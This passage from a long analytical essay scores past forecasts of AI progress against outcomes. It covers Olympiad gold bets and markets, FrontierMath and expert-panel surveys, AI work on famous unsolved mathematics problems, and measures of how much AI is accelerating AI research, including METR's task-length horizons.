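Many of them started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest proposed by people working on formal proof. Its organisers wanted the problems and proofs written in Lean and the AI released as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said that his 16% was about whether the technical ability would exist. Christiano accepted formal or ordinary proofs, provided the AI was finished before the contest. He gave the AI the same time limit as the students, allowed no partial credit, and required it to choose one answer per problem by itself, so that a company could not make a hundred attempts and submit the best.

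| Question | Main condition | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet | AI built before the contest, within human time limits | Yes |
| Manifold, public AI | People outside the laboratory could use the AI before the contest | No |
| Polymarket | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize confirms a win | Priced at almost zero |
| Metaculus | AI released as open source | Still open |

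Christiano conceded, and Manifold resolved the first question as yes in December 2025. It had already resolved *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) as no on 29 July, because both winning systems were unreleased and no public model had come close to gold.

The prediction market Polymarket relied on the Grand Challenge and on the AIMO Prize, a fund for open-source mathematical AI, to confirm the result. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists the last trades in the market, which had handled about $1 million. People were selling "yes" bets for a tenth of a cent on the dollar, months after two companies had reached the gold threshold. Anyone who had bought "yes" because they expected AI to become good enough lost their money, even though they were right about AI.

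Price differences between sites were therefore poor evidence of disagreement about AI. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*, another real-money market, also depended on the Grand Challenge's committee and the prize's sponsor, and at one point stood at 30 cents. A trader in the discussion of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noted that money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at about 70%. Another replied that the money markets were probably about open-source AI. The average of the two prices, 50%, would not have been a forecast for either question. Before the contest, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard worried that a lot of money might depend on his opinion of whether anyone had met the Grand Challenge.

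The open-source condition also matters when judging the forecasts on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). Some time after the silver-level result, the forecasters' median was July 2026, with half of their probability between March 2025 and October 2028. That median is a year later than the first gold scores, but it may be exactly right for an open-source system, because no public system won gold in 2025 and July 2026 was the next chance to do so.

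A looser rule would have put the milestone in 2024, when AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 took two to three days to earn 28 points, one short of gold. Ralph Furman argued on Jiang's forum that this was morally a gold medal, because any student who had solved those four problems would have picked up a point on the other two. Joseph Myers, who attended the 2025 Olympiad, disagreed. He wrote that coordinators are good at refusing such points and that the obvious first ideas on the hardest problems often earn nothing.

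If 2024 counts, the wait ratios for the tournament medians fall to 0.15 for superforecasters and 0.25 for domain experts. If the first qualifying system is an open-source one from 2026, they rise to 0.3 and 0.5. The second rule doubles the ratios, but both forecasts are poor under either rule. The choice of rule matters much more when judging a probability for a single deadline. Christiano's 8% was badly wrong under his own rule but would have looked sensible under Metaculus's.

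The outcome of Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem depended on how he had defined "hardest". In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no student managed. Christiano normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but under his rules problem 3 would count instead if it was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed on problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither company's model solved it. So the event he had rated at 4% did not happen by his deadline, while the one he had rated at 8% did.

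Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually hard. Language models then solved problem 3, which technically met the forecast's condition. But Chen had rated that problem's difficulty at only 25, and Epoch AI found that the solutions showed no abilities beyond those earlier models had already demonstrated.

### Expecting a different kind of system

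Christiano later explained that he had thought that if anything won gold, it would be a fairly traditional theorem prover in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. It would solve the two easiest problems, geometry, and certain kinds of equations and inequalities that can be worked out by methodical calculation. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which often require an idea not found in textbooks.

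This described 2024 well. AlphaProof solved that year's hardest problem with what Epoch AI calls a long, tedious case-by-case analysis, and it failed on both combinatorics problems. Christiano estimated that such skills would win gold in 10% to 20% of years. He attributed his forecasting error mainly to the speed of progress, which he placed near the 90th percentile of his expectations, and partly to a habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field.

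Even weeks before the contest, most people who expected gold expected it from a prover. Jiang thought Google's internal system would score at least 30 points and the best general language models between 8 and 21. Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. It reasoned that developers had made language models good at mathematics by rewarding them for correct final answers, which a computer can check instantly. A proof has no such answer to check, and the models had learned to take shortcuts.

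OpenAI said it had found a way to train on tasks without clear-cut rewards. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans*, a team of three people began the project only a few months before the contest. Nobody outside the company could have extrapolated from the project. In 2021, Wei forecast that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

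The IMO gold result resembles AlphaGo in two ways. People had judged the prospects of one method and a different one succeeded, and a wealthy company took an interest in a problem that had attracted little money. Christiano had written in early 2022 that investment in theorem proving had been low and that there was practically no trend to extrapolate. But people disagree about how sharp a break AlphaGo was. In a published 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump.

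The comparison fails on timing, however. Go programs had stalled for about three years when neural networks overtook them, so without the new method the milestone would have come later. Formal provers were still improving: they were one point short of gold in 2024, and in 2025 a prover from the company Harmonic solved the same five problems as the language models. Gold would probably have come at about the same time even if nobody had trained a language model to write proofs. Forecasters did not foresee general reasoning models, which explains why they were wrong about the winner. It explains much less of an error of five or ten years in the date, because the kind of system they did foresee also progressed much faster than they expected. AlphaProof included a language model, so faster progress in language models may explain both surprises.

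The two milestones also differ in what they imply about other abilities. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas OpenAI and Google used models that also write, code and answer questions. Christiano said in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, though he also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

How much the 2025 result should change anyone's views depends on whether proofs are really hard to check. One critic of OpenAI's announcement argued that they are not, because a computer can in principle verify any proof once someone has translated it into a formal language. Training might have exploited that property even if OpenAI never used a formal checker, and the method might then fail on tasks that lack it, such as acting sensibly in the real world over a long period. Epoch AI was most impressed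 that the models could write sound proofs in a form that software could not check automatically, though experts can judge such proofs by well-established standards. Each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

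## FrontierMath and unsolved mathematical problems, 2024 to 2026

By late 2024, it was public knowledge that earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU had been too low. Forecasts for FrontierMath, the next hard mathematics benchmark, can show whether later forecasters corrected for this. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024. It consists of a few hundred original problems, each with an answer that a program can check, such as a number or a matrix. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The best models solved 2% of the problems at first, and several groups forecast how quickly that would change.

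### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and that they promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among their contacts. Lifland had been a forecaster in Steinhardt's 2021 contest.

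These respondents mostly expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, but few for more than five years.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at end of 2025 | 80% ranges containing the score |
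|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

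On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the quality of the code that the AI starts with, and a score of 1 matches the quality of an expert's solution. Scores are not percentages and can go above 1. The FrontierMath figures are for the original version of the main problem set, which Epoch AI now calls Tiers 1–3.

The median forecasts were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and almost exact on two. On the log-odds scale, respondents expected about half of the actual gain on Cybench, three-quarters of it on OSWorld, and 1.4 times the actual gain on SWE-bench Verified. The Hypermind group had expected only about a quarter of the first year's gain on MATH. Some respondents gave 80% confidence ranges, and about 81% of these contained the result across the five benchmarks. All five forecasts were for the same date, though, so the results are not independent.

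Part of the Cybench error came from an outdated starting point. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, and learned only later that a US government institute had measured 45%. If respondents had expected the same log-odds gain from 45%, their forecast would have been 71%, which would have removed almost half of the error. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

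On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned that companies tune their models for it and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. Both claims were reasonable, and Epoch AI was puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%. But forecasters cannot work out from the S-shape alone how fast a system will move along the curve.

#### Two opposite errors on FrontierMath

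The FrontierMath median was so accurate because two errors cancelled out. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had solved about a quarter of the problems. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 points too low, or near 10%, so o3's reported score had already passed the forecast for the end of 2025. The median from after the announcement was about 10 points too high, or near 50%.

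AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the 413 people in the final ranking answered before o3 and 275 after it. The overall median of 40% depended on that mix. If the survey had closed in early December, it would have been another well-known case of forecasters underestimating AI.

The later respondents overshot largely because they saw OpenAI's own measurement of o3, a score of 24%. In Epoch AI's tests, which were used for the final result, o3 got at most 18.7%. Going from 24% to 50% is a gain of 1.15 in log-odds, and the same gain from 18.7% leads to 42%, close to the actual 40.7%.

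Adding 30 points to every forecast in January 2025, to correct for the error that o3 had exposed, would have given about 80%. The respondents had already corrected for this error by looking at the new score. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey also admits to overreacting to o3. In May 2025 this researcher expected the score to pass 50% comfortably by December, and thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast.

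#### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

Respondents did worse at forecasting AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained that figure, the lowest share for any question.

The survey materials again used an out-of-date baseline. They gave total revenue as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so an up-to-date baseline would have removed only a small part of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold that year.

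The forecasters overestimated public concern about computers and technology. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and fewer than 0.5% named computers or technology in 2024. The forecasters expected 2% by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. They had underestimated revenue, though both revenue and poll results are clear numbers.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. But OpenAI had rewritten its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to void the weapons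 question for that reason. Without that question, the score would be 0.14, which is fairly good.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and Todd's forecasts

The AI Digest respondents had chosen to take part because they were interested in fast AI progress. A more conventional group of experts forecast results on the same benchmark much less accurately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a series of monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff from leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

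In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought a score of 90% or more by 2030 was more likely than not. AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored his own and other people's forecasts.

Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The score passed 32% before the end of 2025. His 2026 forecast was also lower than the AI Digest respondents' median for the end of 2025, although he made it more than half a year after they made theirs. Everyone had access to evidence that forecasters had been too cautious, but groups differed greatly in how far they acted on it.

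In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, soon after the survey closed on 20 December. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, when he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. The 33% and 53% scores may come from different sets of problems, because the benchmark's organisers keep adding new ones.

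A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, each of the top four models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, and a score of 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. Together, the four earlier models had solved three different problems, so the number of problems AI could solve grew by less than the jump from one to five suggests. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to one more solved problem, which was too low, but the size of the error is uncertain.

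The institute had published its results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY two months before this survey, and it described the new forecasts as another case of underestimation. The median expert evidently repeated the error despite this published record, though many panellists may never have read it.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points and too little in log-odds. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

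Revenue forecasts show how such a correction can go too far. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over research unusually fast, had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, but he thinks this may be too high.

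Company leaders were the only group that Todd found mostly too optimistic. Events they said were six months away tended to take six to 18 months, a wait ratio between 1 and 3.

### From 2% to 94%

Forecasters would have benefited from thinking about FrontierMath scores in log-odds. The best score was 2% at the end of November 2024, 40.7% at the end of December 2025, and 94% by about the middle of September 2026. In log-odds, these scores are −3.89, −0.38 and 2.75. The log-odds rose by 3.52 over the first 13 months, or 0.27 a month, and by 3.13 over the next eight and a half months, or 0.37 a month.

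AI gained 39 percentage points and then 53, which looks like a sharp acceleration on that scale. In log-odds the two gains are similar in size, though the second took less time. A forecaster at the end of 2025 might have assumed that scores would keep rising at the 2025 rate.

| Date | Constant rate in log-odds | Constant rate in percentage points | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2026 | 87% | 66% | 94% |
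| End of December 2026 | 95% | 76% | – |

The log-odds forecast would have been about three months late. A straight-line forecast in percentage points would have been much too low in September, but still far more accurate than 32%.

This comparison is unfair to Todd and the panel, who made their forecasts before the score reached 40.7%. But in August 2025, a forecaster using o3's 18.7% as the latest score could have calculated a rise of 2.42 units in nine months, again 0.27 a month. At that pace, the score would reach about 94% at the end of 2026. Todd's forecast of 32% implied a sixth of that pace.

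But the same score could justify a much lower forecast. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so almost all of the rise had come in a single month, and a forecaster could reasonably have treated it as a jump that might not happen again. Two data points always fit a constant rate, so they couldn't show whether progress was steady. Forecasters who knew about the log-odds scale still had to choose which months to measure the rate over, and depending on that choice, their forecasts could have ranged from no progress to near saturation.

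#### A change of version

The 40.7% and the 94% are also scores on different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the original 300 problems and removed five.

If no model could get credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the original version was 57%, and a score of 40.7% meant that AI had solved 71% of the sound problems. This assumption is extreme, because some of the errors may have been harmless, but scores from shortly before the change are consistent with such a ceiling. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives scores of 52% and 42% on two parts of the original set.

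The gain up to September 2026 is only 1.86 units, or 0.22 a month, if the starting score is 71%, and 0.37 a month if it is 40.7%. The first rate is slower than in 2025 and the second is faster, so the published scores do not show whether AI progress on these problems sped up or slowed down in 2026.

Todd's forecast for 2026 was too low on either version of the test, since the score on the original had already passed 32%. The panel's forecast of 75% for 2030 is harder to judge. If the original version had a ceiling of 57%, no system could have reached 75% on it, and the forecast turned out too low only because Epoch AI repaired the test.

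Another possible complication is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to all of the original Tier 1–3 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, and to the solutions of 237 of them. If this had helped its models, they should do better on those 237 than on the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI held back. GPT-5.4 Pro did score higher on the 237 (the 52% mentioned above, against 42%), but the difference was small enough to be chance. On Tier 4, a later set of about 50 even harder problems, the same model did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen.

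Scores on Tier 4 rose as they had on the easier tiers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38%. These scores are all on the original version. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), also reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

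### Problems that nobody had solved

Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author already knew. The criterion for solving an unsolved problem is just as strict, but there is no score that rises before the problem is solved. If forecasters underestimate benchmark scores because they misread the early part of an S-shaped curve, they should not underestimate progress on unsolved problems for the same reason.

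The longest record of forecasts comes from the survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace's group first ran in 2016. For the 2023 edition, the group questioned 2,778 researchers. One task was, in VentureBeat's words, solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem". The median answer was 27 years, or about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025.

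The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and received 1,580 answers, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports a new median date of about 2054 for this task. The wording was probably the same or nearly the same, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the questions as almost identical from year to year.

In a year when AI improved quickly at mathematics, researchers moved their forecast date for this milestone about four years later, and the expected wait grew from 27 years to about 30. This fits Alexander's suspicion that researchers give much the same wait whatever year they are asked.

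On a related question, researchers' forecasts did move in the right direction. In 2016 they expected AI to need 50 years to produce theorems fit for top journals, and in 2023 they expected 22, which brought the expected date forward by about 21 years. If AI had reached that level by August 2026, the wait ratio (actual wait divided by forecast wait) would be about 0.2 for the first forecast and 0.13 for the second. The later forecast would then be no more accurate relative to the time remaining.

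The LEAP experts expected a Millennium problem to be solved sooner. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, and the news site Aigazine gives their figure for 2030 as 20%. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter below 30%. Those with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and the rise in FrontierMath scores. Those with low forecasts argued that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career and remain unsolved.

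Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He, too, had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium problems. The proof is written in Lean, and a computer has checked it.

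| Forecaster | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | About 2050 | Wait ratio 0.11 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Wait ratio 0.07 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Brier score 0.64 for 2030; wait ratio about 0.1 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 | Brier score 0.86 |

The wait ratio for the LEAP experts assumes that their probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, which would bring it to 50% in about 2038.

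As with Olympiad gold, whether the proof meets the milestone depends on how much of the work AI must do alone. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The LEAP question allows for substantial help from AI, so the proof resolves it. The researchers' survey is worded less clearly, and anyone who read it as requiring AI to work alone could argue that the milestone is still open. OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. Scoring the forecasts against that date would make the milestone two months earlier and hardly change the ratios.

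#### More than one famous case

The Riemann hypothesis is a single case, and the censoring problem fully applies to it. A list of problems chosen without regard to outcome would be better evidence.

djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, compiled one in December 2026 for *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four.

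No group seems to have forecast this count in advance. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so a forecaster taking the outside view would have expected at most one in six months. The actual number was over 60 times the historical average. Simple rules of this kind did well in the 2022 tournament, but a forecaster using one here would have done worse than any discussed so far, because the method of solving problems had changed.

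Some warning signs came in the months before. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, also found with Claude, and in August OpenAI published results on ten more problems. A single problem gives no partial score, but anyone can measure progress on a collection of problems by counting how many have been solved.

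*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 on a website of open questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

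The same model solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, so Todd and the cautious LEAP experts were right that unsolved problems are much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers, at least at this price. But they were wrong to expect that AI would take many years to go from solving those difficult problems to solving the most famous unsolved ones, on which companies would spend far more than $300.

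Adamczewski and Bloom also repeat a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and rarely say how much computing or human guidance a result took. These omissions make AI look more reliable at solving open problems than it is. They do not affect djbinder's count, which is out of a fixed total of 100 problems, or the date of the Riemann proof.

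#### Whether a graded score matters

Forecasters underestimated AI at least as badly on unsolved problems as on FrontierMath. The LEAP experts expected AI to take more than five years to score 75% on FrontierMath, but it passed that score within about 15 months, a wait ratio of roughly 0.2 or less. Their ratio for the Millennium problems was about 0.1. Forecasters can therefore underestimate progress on problems that have no graded score. A graded score also doesn't guarantee that they will, as the forecasts for Angry Birds and carbon capture showed.

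FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis are not independent, though, because both belong to mathematics and the same improvement in AI's reasoning may account for both surprises. Both also have a strict rule for success, and a failed attempt at either uses only computing time. Lean strengthens both features by making the feedback automatic. The evidence from unsolved problems rules out the graded score as the cause of the surprises, but strict rules and failures that use only computing time remain possible causes.

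djbinder found no support for a narrower explanation, that AI succeeds on open problems only when it can search for a counterexample, a task with quick feedback. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

A graded score may help forecasters recover from an underestimate. When o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about a quarter, the median AI Digest forecast rose from roughly 10% to 50% within weeks. Researchers had no such score for the Millennium problems, and between 2023 and 2024 they moved their forecast date in the wrong direction. But the two groups also differed in other ways, since the AI Digest respondents were enthusiasts who followed each new model closely. The LEAP experts also had FrontierMath scores, yet they expected progress to slow to a fraction of its recent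 pace.

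## Research automation and driverless cars: forecasts without an agreed score

No single result shows whether AI has automated AI research. Forecasts about chess and Olympiad gold had such a result, even though people argued over the right date for chess and the rules for the Olympiad. A researcher chooses a question, writes code, runs experiments on expensive chips, interprets them and decides what to try next. AI can take over one of these tasks without speeding up the others. Measuring the overall effect also requires knowing how fast research would have gone without AI, and no company runs a second laboratory without AI for comparison.

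The Forecasting Research Institute designed one late-2025 wave of the LEAP expert survey to learn whether experts expected AI to improve AI development so much that capabilities would explode. With no agreed score for research automation, the survey asked about a programming benchmark, the share of beginners among new hires at technology companies, company value per employee, and data-centre capacity. All of these can be measured, but they could all change while people still directed the research.

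### Four measures and what they report

| Measure | Recent reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 90% at Anthropic, September 2026 | More code need not mean more results |
| Share of research work led by AI | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Speed-up of AI progress | None significant at Google DeepMind, October 2026; about double at Anthropic | Depends on a guess about progress without AI |
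| Length of task AI can complete | About a human working week, November 2026 | The tasks are tidier than real research |

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic gave the figure for code in a securities filing, where it also said that each engineer contributes over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Research has not sped up 45-fold. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, has examined why the two can differ, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding takes half of a project's time, and every result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, then even coding that took no time would at most double the project's speed and engineers' code output. A much larger rise in output means that engineers are writing code they would not have bothered with before, for example to test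 more ideas, and good ideas may be no more common than they were.

The second figure comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That is a rise of at least 3.5 units in log-odds over six months, as much as FrontierMath scores gained in their first 13 months. But mathematicians had fixed the right answers on FrontierMath in advance, whereas deciding whether Claude "led" a piece of research takes judgment, and Anthropic used AI models to make that decision.

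Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI development in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of a recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. AI may have begun to matter more in the weeks between the two accounts, or the company and Kavukcuoglu may have meant different things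 by a speed-up.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a much higher estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. They guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

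The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny, that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Even this measure of research speed is therefore built from scored tasks, so research would look faster than it was if companies got better specifically at raising benchmark scores.

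Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, nevertheless concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He also thought a doubling of speed ruled out the strongest form of the objection that a shortage of chips for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra AI labour. The shortage could still reduce that benefit later.

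Anthropic has a written rule that could serve as resolution criteria. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that capabilities be advancing, or be about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its filing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" it. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private version of the same report. The plausible range for this measurement runs from 1.3 to 3, so a threshold of two would need a much more precise measurement to give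 a clear answer.

### The length of a task

METR's own measure, the time horizon, comes closest to a public score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve:

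log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.7, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours.

The time is how long a human takes to do the task, not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the humans know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but this did not mean it had an even chance at every task of roughly that length. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed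 results on the rest.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that error would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

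Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Advancing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length. Anyone who extrapolated from AI's progress over the easier range could have overestimated its progress over the harder one.

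METR published a longer set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold each year.

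METR also tested models on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers struggle to train models to choose a research direction because success is slow to confirm. A forecaster could therefore predict the time horizon perfectly and still be wrong about when AI will run a research project.

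### Amodei's forecast about code

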